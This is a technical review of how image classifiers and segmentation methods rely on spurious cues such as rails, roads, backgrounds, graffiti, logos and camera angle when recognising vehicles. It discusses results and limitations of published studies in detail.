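The two models' relevance maps differ most for boats. The Fisher model put most of its relevance on the water below the boat, while the network put most of it on the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher model to do much worse on boats out of the water, although the two models' precision on boats differs by less than seven points. They conclude that deep networks base their decisions on the object itself and ignore its context.

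Trains don't fit that conclusion. The network's ratio for trains was 0.41, against 0.38 for the Fisher model. A difference that small means little, but the network did not use less context than the older model. Its ratio for trains was also the highest of any vehicle class. Among all classes, only chairs (0.68), sofas (0.61) and dining tables (0.50) had higher ratios, and bottles tied with trains.

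The network had the higher ratio in eight of the 20 classes. Most of the gap between the two averages comes from aeroplanes, birds and boats, which usually appear against sky or water. Without those three classes, the averages are 0.36 for the Fisher model and 0.33 for the network. The conclusion that networks depend less on the background therefore rests largely on a few classes in which the Fisher model depended on it unusually heavily.

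Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the Fisher model's low ratios for cars, bicycles and motorbikes to all three appearing on streets. A street therefore can't help a model tell them apart. Rails are more useful because, of the 20 classes, only trains run on them.

The ratio has weaknesses as evidence about rails. It counts everything outside the box as context, including the platform, the overhead wires and the sky. For the network, 0.41 therefore shows that a good deal of relevance lay outside the train, but not that it lay on the track, and the printed maps of trains can't settle this because they come only from the Fisher model. The ratio can also miss relevance on the track, because the box around a train at an angle to the camera contains some ballast and rail.

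Comparing the ratio across classes is also risky, because it tends to be higher for larger objects and trains probably fill more of the frame than cars do. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two models on trains, since both were tested on the same pictures with the same boxes.

A better network might still rely less on context. On ImageNet pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues found lower ratios for GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate network, than for CaffeNet. They grouped the results by how well the networks recognised the classes, so we can't tell whether GoogLeNet also relied less on context for trains.

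### Why picture-level labels can't separate train from track

Outlining every object by hand is slow, so many researchers try to teach a program to do it using only labels for whole pictures, which is called weakly supervised segmentation. They usually train an ordinary classifier, compute a CAM for each picture, treat the brightest part of the map as a rough outline, and train a second network on these outlines, but this method works badly for trains.

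Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, explain why image labels may not teach a network to tell trains from rails. If every picture of a train contains rails and no other picture does, the label "contains a train" could just as well mean "contains rails". Collecting more such pictures wouldn't help, because their labels wouldn't distinguish the two either. In real collections, the network has to learn the difference from the few pictures that show one without the other.

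In *Fine-grained Background Representation for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Yin, Im and colleagues (2024) attribute the mistaking of rails for part of a train to the classifier's training loss, which has one term for each object class and none for the background. The loss doesn't reward the network for learning that rails belong to the background, so a map computed from the network's features can easily assign them to the train.

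Kolesnikov and Lampert's remedy depends on the network distinguishing things that the labels do not. Carriages and rails look different, so the network's inner layers probably represent them differently, even if it counts both as evidence for "train". The researchers therefore collected every region that the maps had marked as train, across all the training pictures, and recorded the network's internal features for each one. A clustering algorithm sorted the regions into two to four groups by similarity. For each group, a person looked at heatmaps on about a dozen pictures and marked it as "object" or "distractor", which took a few seconds per class. The program then discarded any region that best matched a distractor group.

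On the 2012 edition of VOC, they found significant distractors for only two of the 20 classes, boats and trains. They removed the distractor regions, retrained the segmentation network and measured the change in intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the area they cover together. The IoU for trains rose by 10.0 percentage points on the validation pictures and 18.9 on the test pictures. For boats it rose by 12.9 and 14.2 points, and for the other classes it barely changed.

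Trains and boats were unusual among the VOC classes in having this problem, but it was common in ImageNet. Of its 1,000 classes, 182 had at least one distractor group, and a person could go through all of them in less than six hours. Removing the distractors raised the share of correct boxes from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. In a few classes, it lowered the share. For example, a box around a whole person often overlaps enough with a bath towel to count as correct, so wrongly including the person in the map had improved the score.

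The gain for trains is good evidence that the original maps covered a lot of background. It is also evidence that the network could distinguish trains from background, since otherwise the clustering would have mixed carriages with track. But the method corrects only the map, so a classifier that gave a high score to an empty track before the correction would still do so afterwards.

### Counting the pixels of track

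A measurement of rails alone needs pictures in which someone has outlined the rails. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Railroad is not a Train*, used PASCAL-Context, a set of labels that covers whole VOC scenes, including the track and the platform. From these they computed a confusion ratio,

confusion ratio = track pixels wrongly labelled "train" ÷ train pixels correctly labelled "train",

and the same for platforms. A ratio of 0.11 means that for every 100 pixels of train the map gets right, it also takes in 11 pixels of track.

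| Method | Track: confusion ratio | Track: IoU for train | Platform: confusion ratio | Platform: IoU for train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.11 | 52.9 | 0.09 | 49.6 |
| SEAM | 0.24 | 48.6 | 0.20 | 45.5 |
| SGAN | 0.02 | 48.8 | 0.01 | 36.3 |
| EPS (Lee and colleagues) | 0.02 | 78.1 | 0.01 | 73.0 |

CAM mislabels less track as train than one might expect. Its IoU of 52.9 implies about 89 wrong pixels for every 100 correct ones, counting both missed parts of the train and background labelled as train, and only 11 of the 89 are track. The ratio of track to train is therefore about 0.11, compared with 0.74 for water to boat. Lee and colleagues explain the low ratio for trains by saying that CAM tends to mark only the part of the picture that best distinguishes the class, which leaves out less distinctive parts such as the rails. SEAM, an earlier method that trains the map to cover the whole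 object, also marks more of the track, and its ratio is more than twice as high.

If that explanation is right, the classifier relied mainly on the train and only secondarily on the track. The confusion ratio is not enough to tell, because it isn't adjusted for how much of the image the track covers. For example, if a train covered 5,000 pixels and the rails 600, a map that marked 2,500 pixels of the train and 275 of the rails would have a confusion ratio of 0.11. Yet it would mark similar shares of the two, 50% of the train and 46% of the rails. Rails cover less of an image than water does, which may account for part of the difference between trains and boats.

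Lee and colleagues' own method, EPS, uses a "saliency map", but the term has a different meaning in their paper. It refers to the output of a separate program that marks whatever object stands out in a picture, without identifying it or using the classifier. The program usually marks a train but not the track under it. EPS gives the classifier an extra "background" class and penalizes it during training whenever the combined maps of the objects differ from the saliency map. This pushes the classifier to assign the rails to the background class.

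The program that marks prominent objects also makes mistakes. In one picture, it marked a train but missed the small people near it, and a classifier trained to match its output would have learned to treat people as background. EPS therefore compares a class's map with the prominent objects only if the two overlap by more than 40%. Otherwise, it counts that class as background for the comparison.

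With EPS, the ratio for track fell from 0.11 to 0.02 and the IoU for trains rose from 52.9 to 78.1. The IoU matters as much as the ratio because a method can avoid the track without outlining the train well. SGAN, which also uses prominent objects, had the same ratio as EPS but an IoU of only 48.8.

The improvement came from information that the picture labels didn't contain. The standard version of EPS gets this information from a program trained on other pictures, in which people had marked the prominent objects pixel by pixel. With a program trained without such markings, the average IoU over all classes on the validation pictures fell only from 71.0 to 68.8, so the markings help but aren't essential. Unlike Kolesnikov and Lampert, Lee and colleagues changed the classifier's training as well as its map. But they measured where the map falls, and a classifier with a cleaner map could still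 raise its score for "train" when rails are present.

### Do newer models still mark the rails?

Many newer methods replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch using information from all the others, but the problem remains. *Separate and Conquer* (2024) reports that the maps of two earlier transformer methods, AFA and ToCo, often mark the railway as part of the train. The paper's own method, designed to separate things that occur together, reached an IoU of 62.2 and a confusion ratio of 0.54 for trains with railways.

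This confusion ratio counts every pixel wrongly labelled "train", not just track, so it can't be compared with Lee and colleagues' 0.11. Combining it with the IoU gives about 61 wrong pixels for every 100 correct ones. About 54 of those 61 were background labelled as train. The rest were train pixels that the method missed, so it found nearly all of the train.

In *DiCLIP*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used the same broad ratio to compare eight methods on the VOC validation pictures. Three of the eight, including their own, use CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture and was trained on 400 million picture-text pairs. The table shows the range of results for pictures that contain only one VOC class.

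| All wrong pixels ÷ correct pixels | Five methods without CLIP | Three methods with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.48–0.62 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Boat | 0.20–1.16 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Bus | 0.05–0.08 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Car | 0.04–0.15 | 0.06–0.09 |

The programs without CLIP wrongly labelled about one pixel as train for every two they labelled correctly. For buses, they labelled less than one wrongly for every ten correctly. The newest of the five, from 2025, had 0.50 wrong pixels per correct one for trains, no better than AFA's 0.48 from 2022. Yang and colleagues don't say what the wrong pixels showed. Track is the most likely candidate, since buses are also large and box-shaped but had a much lower ratio of wrong pixels.

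Consistent with that reading, the ratio for trains without CLIP fell to between 0.24 and 0.38 when the picture also contained another VOC class, such as a person, while the ratio for buses rose slightly. The people and other objects may have taken up space that would otherwise have shown track, though the pictures could differ in other ways.

The low figures for CLIP don't mean that it ignores rails when left to itself. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) applied Grad-CAM to CLIP's score for each class and found that trains were usually confused with "railway". The remedy was to make the phrases compete. It uses a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

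share of "train" = exp(score of "train") ÷ sum of exp(score) over all phrases,

and then computes the map for the share instead of the score. It also adds a list of background phrases to the competition. *Frozen CLIP* (2024), one of the three CLIP-based methods in the comparison, uses a list of this kind with 25 entries, among them "railway" and "railroad".

With just two phrases, "train" and "railroad", the calculation is simple. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much it raises the score. When the score is replaced by the share, the weight becomes proportional to

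(rise in the score of "train") − (rise in the score of "railroad").

Suppose a feature map that responds to rails raises the score for "train" by 2 and the score for "railroad" by 5. Ordinary Grad-CAM weights it by +2, so the rails are highlighted in the attribution map for "train". In the version where classes compete, the weight is proportional to 2 − 5 = −3, and the rails disappear from the attribution map. In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, competition between classes and the background phrases together raised the IoU for trains from 43.8 to 57.5.

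The new map is a real improvement for anyone who wants the outline of a train, but it is much weaker as evidence of what CLIP relies on. It marks what makes "train" a better description than "railroad", and rails don't. The same rails could still raise CLIP's score for "train" when the alternative is "bus". The method also requires someone to think of the rails in advance and write them down. *Cross Language Image Matching for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022), an earlier method based on CLIP, likewise used hand-written lists of backgrounds, such as "a photo of river" for boats.

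Yang and colleagues' method relies less on such lists. They generated 50 images for each class, used CLIP to separate object from background, and stored features of both. The method then compares each patch of a real photograph with the stored features. Its ratio for trains was 0.07, the lowest of the eight. But here too the outline comes from extra information about backgrounds, so the low ratio doesn't show that the underlying model has stopped using rails.

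Another doubt is that a transformer's map may exaggerate the model's use of the rails. Zhang and Hsu (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, compared a transformer with a convolutional network on photographs of factory smoke, where chimneys are a spurious cue, as rails are for trains. The transformer's maps had sharper edges but more often highlighted the surroundings. Zhang and Hsu suggest that this happens because a transformer mixes information from the whole picture into every patch, even patches with little in them. If so, a bright patch of track may partly reflect the locomotive next to it.

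Removing the train from the picture avoids this difficulty, since any remaining response to "train" must come from something else. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses pictures edited this way to test vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. It finds that the models often name objects that are no longer there but would suit the scene, such as a "train" on railways. It attributes this mainly to the dominance of the language component, which has learned from its training data which objects go with which scenes. An attribution map that marked the empty track would correctly show which part of the picture prompted the word, but not whether the model learned the association from photographs or from text.

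## Roads, graffiti and logos as cues for cars, buses and trucks

Cars, buses and trucks all appear on roads, so a road should be a weaker cue for any one of them than rails are for trains. The lower outside-inside ratios for cars and buses on VOC also suggest this. Researchers have tested how predictions change without the usual surroundings by comparing pictures with and without roads and by pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds. Others have found smaller cues, such as graffiti and logos, that can appear on the vehicle itself.

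### Cars and buses away from the road

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels for surfaces and surroundings such as road. They trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, to give a separate yes or no for each of 171 classes. For each class, they then looked for the other class whose presence made the most difference to its score. For cars and roads, the measure is

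bias = average score for "car" in car pictures with a road ÷ average score for "car" in car pictures without one.

The bias was 1.94 for both cars with roads and buses with roads, so the network was on average almost twice as confident when a road was present. Both pairs were among the 20 with the highest bias, though well below skateboards with people (7.36). Trains and trucks were not among the 20, the lowest of which had a bias of 1.76. This is a little surprising for trains, because their maps often include the track. One possible reason is that images of trains without visible track are often close-ups, in which the train is easy to recognise anyway.

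The researchers then tested the network separately on pictures with and without the road. The table gives the average precision (out of 100) for ordinary training and two remedies.

| Training | Car, road present | Car, no road | Bus, road present | Bus, no road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 36.7 | 86.0 | 40.7 |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 78.5 | 38.2 | 85.3 | 41.6 |
| Split features | 79.2 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 43.9 |

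With ordinary training, the score more than halves when there is no road. But the two sets contain different cars, so this is not an edit test. A car in a picture without a road may be a toy on a carpet or a bumper at the edge of a garden, and either would be hard to recognise whatever the network had learned about roads. Average precision also tends to be lower when fewer of the pictures contain the object.

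The two remedies give some indication of how much of the drop comes from reliance on the road. One penalises the network during training if its CAMs for "car" and "road" overlap. The other splits the network's final features into two halves. Only one half learns from training pictures that show a car without a road, so that half has to recognise cars by something else. Both halves learn from all other pictures.

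Splitting the features raised the average precision for skateboards without people from 14.8 to 34.4. For buses without roads it rose by only 3.2 points, and for cars without roads it didn't rise at all. Either the method failed to remove the reliance on roads, or most cars without roads are hard to recognise. When Singh and colleagues drew a separate CAM for each half of the features, one half marked the car and the other marked the road. These attribution maps alone would have made the method look successful, because the network had apparently separated cars from roads.

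Aerial photographs provide some evidence that a detector needs no explicit rule about where cars can be. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016) trained networks on overhead images of cars and reported detection results that appear better than those of methods with such a rule. The networks may still have used the surroundings, since they may have learned where cars usually are.

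### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

A stricter test keeps the object and changes the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes. One class, "vehicle", combines 42 of ImageNet's original classes. The others are dog, bird, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures.

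The set has seven altered versions. In some, everything inside the object's box is removed. In others, the object is cut out with GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline, and pasted elsewhere. The table gives the accuracy on each version of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the original pictures and the other on the version with random backgrounds. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

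| Version | What the picture shows | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered picture | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 48.8% | 71.1% |
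| Only-FG | Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| No-FG | Background, with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Only-BG-B | Background, with the object's box filled in black | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Background, with the box filled by copies of the scenery | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Both contain the same objects, with the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, but only Mixed-Same has backgrounds that fit the class. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the background gap, and it is 20.2 percentage points for the network trained on original pictures.

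Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures instead would exaggerate the effect. Accuracy falls by 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, even though the new background comes from the right class, and some of that drop is probably due to damage from the pasting. The same problem affects the finding that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. That figure counts pictures the network got right when unaltered and wrong in Mixed-Rand, so it includes any it got wrong because of a badly cut outline.

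The background-only versions are also flawed, because the black rectangle that hides the object shows how big it was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly. The researchers suspect that it used the size of the rectangle. Filling the rectangle with scenery was meant to hide the object's size, but doesn't hide it completely.

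Training on random backgrounds nearly closed the gap, but accuracy on the original pictures fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Part of that fall comes from training on pasted pictures, since a network trained on Mixed-Same reached only 75.0%. The difference of about two points between the two networks is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by no longer using the background.

The accuracies are averages over nine classes, seven of which are animals, so vehicle recognition could depend on the background more or less than the average. The test also treats all vehicles as one class, so calling a bus a truck doesn't count as an error. A road is good evidence for "vehicle" when the alternatives are classes such as fish and insects, but these results provide little evidence about whether a road affects the choice between a bus and a truck.

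Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks rely less on the background when they have to tell similar classes apart, as a network separating minibuses from school buses might, since both appear on streets. They trained networks on the same pictures, sorted into anything from nine broad classes to 144 narrow ones. With the narrowest classes, the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with the broadest. A ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points. Neither the number of classes nor the number of pictures explained this smaller gap, and the researchers leave it as an open question.

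They also looked for the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. These backgrounds were chosen to fool the network, so the figure is a poor guide to how often networks fail on ordinary photographs. The background misled the network in only about 3% of the unaltered test pictures.

In the table, objects on black score lower than objects on a fitting background. This could be because the network relies on the scenery or because black itself disrupts recognition. The later study *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise with the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. A drop on all three is less likely to be due to one unusual backdrop. The study reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how far apart the object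 and its setting are in meaning. If that holds for vehicles, a bus in a car park should be harder to recognise than one on a street, but easier than one in a kitchen.

### Two misleading cues at once

Real photographs often contain several cues that point to the same class. A pickup truck in the country may have a field behind it and a cow beside it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this. Every picture has a car in the centre, a second object on its right and a scene behind them. The classifier labels the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van.

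The researchers assembled the pictures from existing collections. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows and horses. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. Each type of car has 4,000 training pictures, so both cues are wrong in ten of them. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

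On a mix of pictures like the training set, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 97.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual for the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. That last drop left it at 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Two unusual cues cause far more errors than one because their effects on the odds multiply. An urban background is 19 times as common with urban cars as with country cars (95% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of "urban" by 19. An urban object does the same. If a country car has an urban background and a cow beside it, the two cues cancel out, and a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly would decide by the car. If it has an urban background and a fire hydrant, the odds shift towards the wrong answer by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361, and the evidence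 from the car has to be stronger than that. The network's errors are roughly what sensible use of the training data would produce, so more training on the same pictures wouldn't fix them.

Li and colleagues then tested existing remedies and concluded that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut often increases its reliance on another. Many of these remedies need labels that identify the cue in each training picture. The table shows some of the results as accuracies, calculated from the reported overall accuracy and drops.

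| Training method | Both cues usual | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| DI, with background labels | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| gDRO, with background labels | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| SUBG, with object labels | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| DI, with both labels | 89.2% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
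| Last Layer Ensemble | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

DI trains a separate final layer for each type of background and combines their outputs. gDRO gives extra weight to whichever combination of class and cue has the highest loss. SUBG discards pictures until all these combinations are equally common. Each did well on the labeled cue and worse on the other. For example, when DI was given background labels, accuracy on pictures where only the object was unusual fell from 86.4% to 67.7%.

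That fall could occur even if the network gave the object no more weight than before. When only the object is unusual, the background still indicates the right class, which helps the ordinary network. A network that ignores the background loses this help, so it makes more errors.

Averaging over usual and unusual backgrounds removes this complication. An unusual object then lowers accuracy by about 33 points for the ordinary network, 28 for DI and about 40 for gDRO. DI therefore reduced the dependence on the object slightly, although the researchers count it as having made the object shortcut worse. SUBG with object labels strengthened a shortcut most clearly. Averaged over usual and unusual objects, the effect of an unusual background rises from 37 points to 64.

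SUBG's result comes from training on a tenth as many cars while the background remains as strong a cue as before. Only 5% of the cars in each class, or 200 pictures, have an unusual object, so making the four combinations of car and object equally common leaves 800 of the 8,000 training pictures. In those 800, the object no longer predicts the car, but the background still does 95% of the time.

Some methods try to do without labels by treating whatever the network learns early in training as the shortcut. In UrbanCars, the network learned the background cue earlier than the object cue. After one pass through the training pictures, its answers matched the type of background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the type of object in 60.6%. After the next pass, both figures were about 71%. A method that relies on the first pass therefore mostly finds the background and misses the object.

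Last Layer Ensemble, the method proposed in the same paper, did best overall. It makes copies of the training pictures with swapped backgrounds or objects and trains a separate final layer on each kind of alteration. Another layer estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles, and that estimate determines how much weight each final layer's answer gets. The method doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know in advance which cues to swap.

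These effects can't be assumed to be the same size in real car photographs. The researchers chose the 95% figure, and a fire hydrant pasted beside a pasted car is a clearer cue than most real streets contain. UrbanCars shows how two strong cues affect a trained model, but it doesn't measure how often such cues occur.

### Graffiti without a freight car

A cue can also be much smaller than a scene. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that are enough to trigger a class when the object is missing. They found that graffiti can do this for "freight car", ImageNet's class for railway goods wagons.

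Their search begins with the last step of an ordinary classifier, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the network's final features. In their network there are 2,048 of these features. For every training picture of a freight car, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the score. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. This lets them rewrite the score as

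score = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one component, a combination of features that tend to rise and fall together across the class. If some wagons in the training pictures carry graffiti and others don't, one component is likely to capture that difference.

To find out what a component responds to, they started with a plain grey picture and changed it step by step to maximize that component's α. They used a network trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, because an ordinary network would produce pictures that look like noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures gave the highest confidence in the class.

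A person then looked at the generated picture for each component, the five training pictures with the largest α, and Grad-CAM maps for all of them. If these consistently showed something other than the object, the person marked the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

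For freight cars, graffiti was the first component, the one that captured the most variation among the training pictures. To check that graffiti alone was enough for the label "freight car", the researchers sorted the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by this component's α. Among the top 625 that their network classified as freight cars, they found 179 with no freight car in them, which three ordinary ImageNet classifiers also labelled as freight cars. In the ten examples they print, their network's confidence ranges from 79% to 97%.

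Real, unedited pictures of graffiti can produce the answer "freight car" in four different networks, which is stronger evidence than an attribution map. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the cause is mainly the training set, since networks with different designs share the error. A standard test would miss it because ImageNet has no graffiti class, so its test set has few pictures of painted walls.

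But these pictures can't show how often graffiti causes the error, because the researchers chose pictures that caused it. For three other classes, including gondolas, they collected pictures without first looking at any network's predictions. Of ten pictures that showed canals and buildings but no gondola, their network classified eight as "gondola". They didn't run this test for freight cars.

They did add graffiti to other pictures, using an image generator guided by the classifier. In five printed examples, the network originally predicted a stone wall (three times), a moving van and a shopping cart. After the edit, it classified all five as freight cars, with at least 84% confidence. The procedure is designed to raise the score for "freight car", so its success is expected. The result matters because the procedure raised the score by adding graffiti rather than wheels or couplings.

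Measures of context use would miss graffiti on a wagon. The paint lies inside the object's box and outline, so an attribution map that highlighted only the graffiti would have a context share of zero. Whether graffiti counts as part of the wagon is debatable, but the answer doesn't change the error on painted walls.

The researchers turned 100 of the spurious features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each. The vehicle features include a train station for "bullet train", sky and clouds for "trailer truck", and a snowy landscape for "snowplow". Two people checked that none of the pictures shows the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict it anyway. The station pictures complement the maps that mark rails and platforms, because they show that the surroundings can be enough to trigger a train class. The pictures could still contain another kind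 of train, since the rule excludes only bullet trains.

The researchers score a classifier by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real test picture of the class higher confidence than one of these pictures, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average score over the 100 features was 0.63 for the network used in the search and 0.80 for ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network also trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.91 when it had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

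The larger set may help because it has separate classes for some of the spurious features. A network trained to label flags as well as flagpoles may learn to tell them apart, much as the phrase "railroad" helped to separate track from train in CLIP's maps. Even so, a network with a high score can make many errors. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for the class "quill" but still labelled more than 70% of the pictures without a quill as "quill".

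The researchers also use the component analysis for a simple repair that doesn't require retraining the network. Whenever a spurious component's α is positive, they subtract α from the score, which removes the support that graffiti gives to "freight car". This raised the average for their own network from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain was usually much smaller for larger networks. ConvNeXt-L, for example, went from 0.80 to 0.82.

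### Logos on pictures of trucks

Text in a picture can also act as a cue, especially for a model trained with captions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without labels or captions by giving similar internal representations to different crops of the same photograph. To see what each model had learned, the study used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two pictures as similar.

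CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended partly on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained without captions, relied on the truck itself. According to the study, training strengthens CLIP's response to text because text often helps it match a picture with its caption.

In photographs of people with fish, however, all the models responded to the people and not the fish. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the study attributes this to cropping. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops, so recognising the person is enough to match the crops.

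In the study, pasting the logo onto every picture in a set of truck photographs lowered the CLIP model's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Because every picture now had the logo, it could no longer help to tell one type of truck from another. If the model had learned to associate the logo with garbage trucks, adding it probably made the model more likely to classify other trucks as garbage trucks.

A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove that this happened, as a similar test by Li and colleagues shows. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cardboard cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. The researchers put a transparent watermark on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points,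 almost the same as in the truck test, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. Most of CLIP's new errors were therefore unrelated to cartons, and the watermark may just have made the pictures harder to read.

The logo on the trucks was in a corner, where it would hide less, and BiLRP had already shown that CLIP responded to it. Counting how many of the new errors were predictions of "garbage truck" would show whether the logo acted as a cue for that class.

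## Camera angle as a cue

An attribution map can mark graffiti or a logo, but it can't mark a camera angle in the same way, because the angle isn't located in any one part of the picture. Researchers have often found that classifiers fail on vehicles seen from unusual angles, but these failures don't show that the classifiers use the usual angle as a cue.

### Failing at an angle and using it

A classifier is sensitive to viewpoint if it recognises a vehicle from some angles but not others. This can happen simply because some angles were rare in the training data. A classifier uses viewpoint as a shortcut if the angle itself raises the score for a class. It can learn this shortcut only if the angle predicted the class in the training data, as it would if people photographed buses head-on at the stop and trains from the side, along the platform.

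Testing classifiers on buses alone isn't enough. Suppose two classifiers were trained on pictures in which most buses face the camera and most trucks appear from the side.

| Score for "bus" (invented) | Classifier that is only sensitive | Classifier that uses the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Bus from the front | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bus from the side | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Truck from the side | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Truck from the front | 0.05 | 0.55 |

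Turning the bus lowers its bus score by 0.50 for both classifiers, so only the front view of the truck distinguishes them. A higher bus score for that view doesn't prove that a classifier relies on camera angle, because trucks may look more like buses from the front, where both are tall boxes with a windscreen. To check, one could train another classifier on the same vehicles, with every angle equally common in both classes. If its bus score for the truck rises from 0.05 to 0.20 as the truck turns to face the camera, resemblance accounts for about 0.15 of the original rise of 0.50, and the other 0.35 would come from the learned link between angle and class.

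Wrong answers can also show whether a classifier uses camera angle. A classifier that doesn't recognise a vehicle at an unusual angle may label it as almost anything, while one that uses the angle will tend to choose the class usually seen from that angle. With only two classes, a wrong answer is always the other class, but accuracy can still separate the two cases. If buses are usually seen front-on and trucks side-on, a classifier that follows the angle will score below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on side-on buses and front-on trucks.

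*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) applied this principle to simple coloured shapes. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. In the test pictures the cues disagreed, so a shape might have the colour of class 3 and the size of class 1, and the network's answer showed which cue it followed. Three kinds of network followed colour almost every time. One of them, a small convolutional network, also picked up size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order.

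The ranking of cues in this experiment may not carry over to camera angle. The experiment varied orientation by rotating a flat symbol, which keeps the whole symbol visible, whereas moving the camera around a bus replaces its front with its side. If the ranking does carry over, networks should rely on an easier cue, such as the road, instead of camera angle whenever one is available.

### Typical car pictures in different datasets

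The concern about camera angle goes back at least to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 research datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. To remove the influence of the scenery, they repeated the test with cars cut out of images from five of the datasets. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

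Torralba and Efros then looked at the cars that were easiest for the classifier to assign to a dataset. Those from Caltech-101 were strongly skewed towards side views, and those from PASCAL VOC were shown at unusual angles. The ImageNet cars tended to be racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car. Because the classifier had to name the dataset each image came from, a side view was evidence for Caltech-101, and the classifier may well have used it. They didn't measure how much the angle contributed compared with the racing cars or the hidden parts.

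They also trained car classifiers and detectors on one dataset at a time and tested each on all six datasets that had suitable labels. The table gives average precision (out of 100).

| Trained on | Classifier, same dataset | Classifier, other five | Detector, same dataset | Detector, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 100 | 22.2 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 74.3 | 33.4 |
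| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 69.8 | 51.9 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 72.4 | 44.8 |

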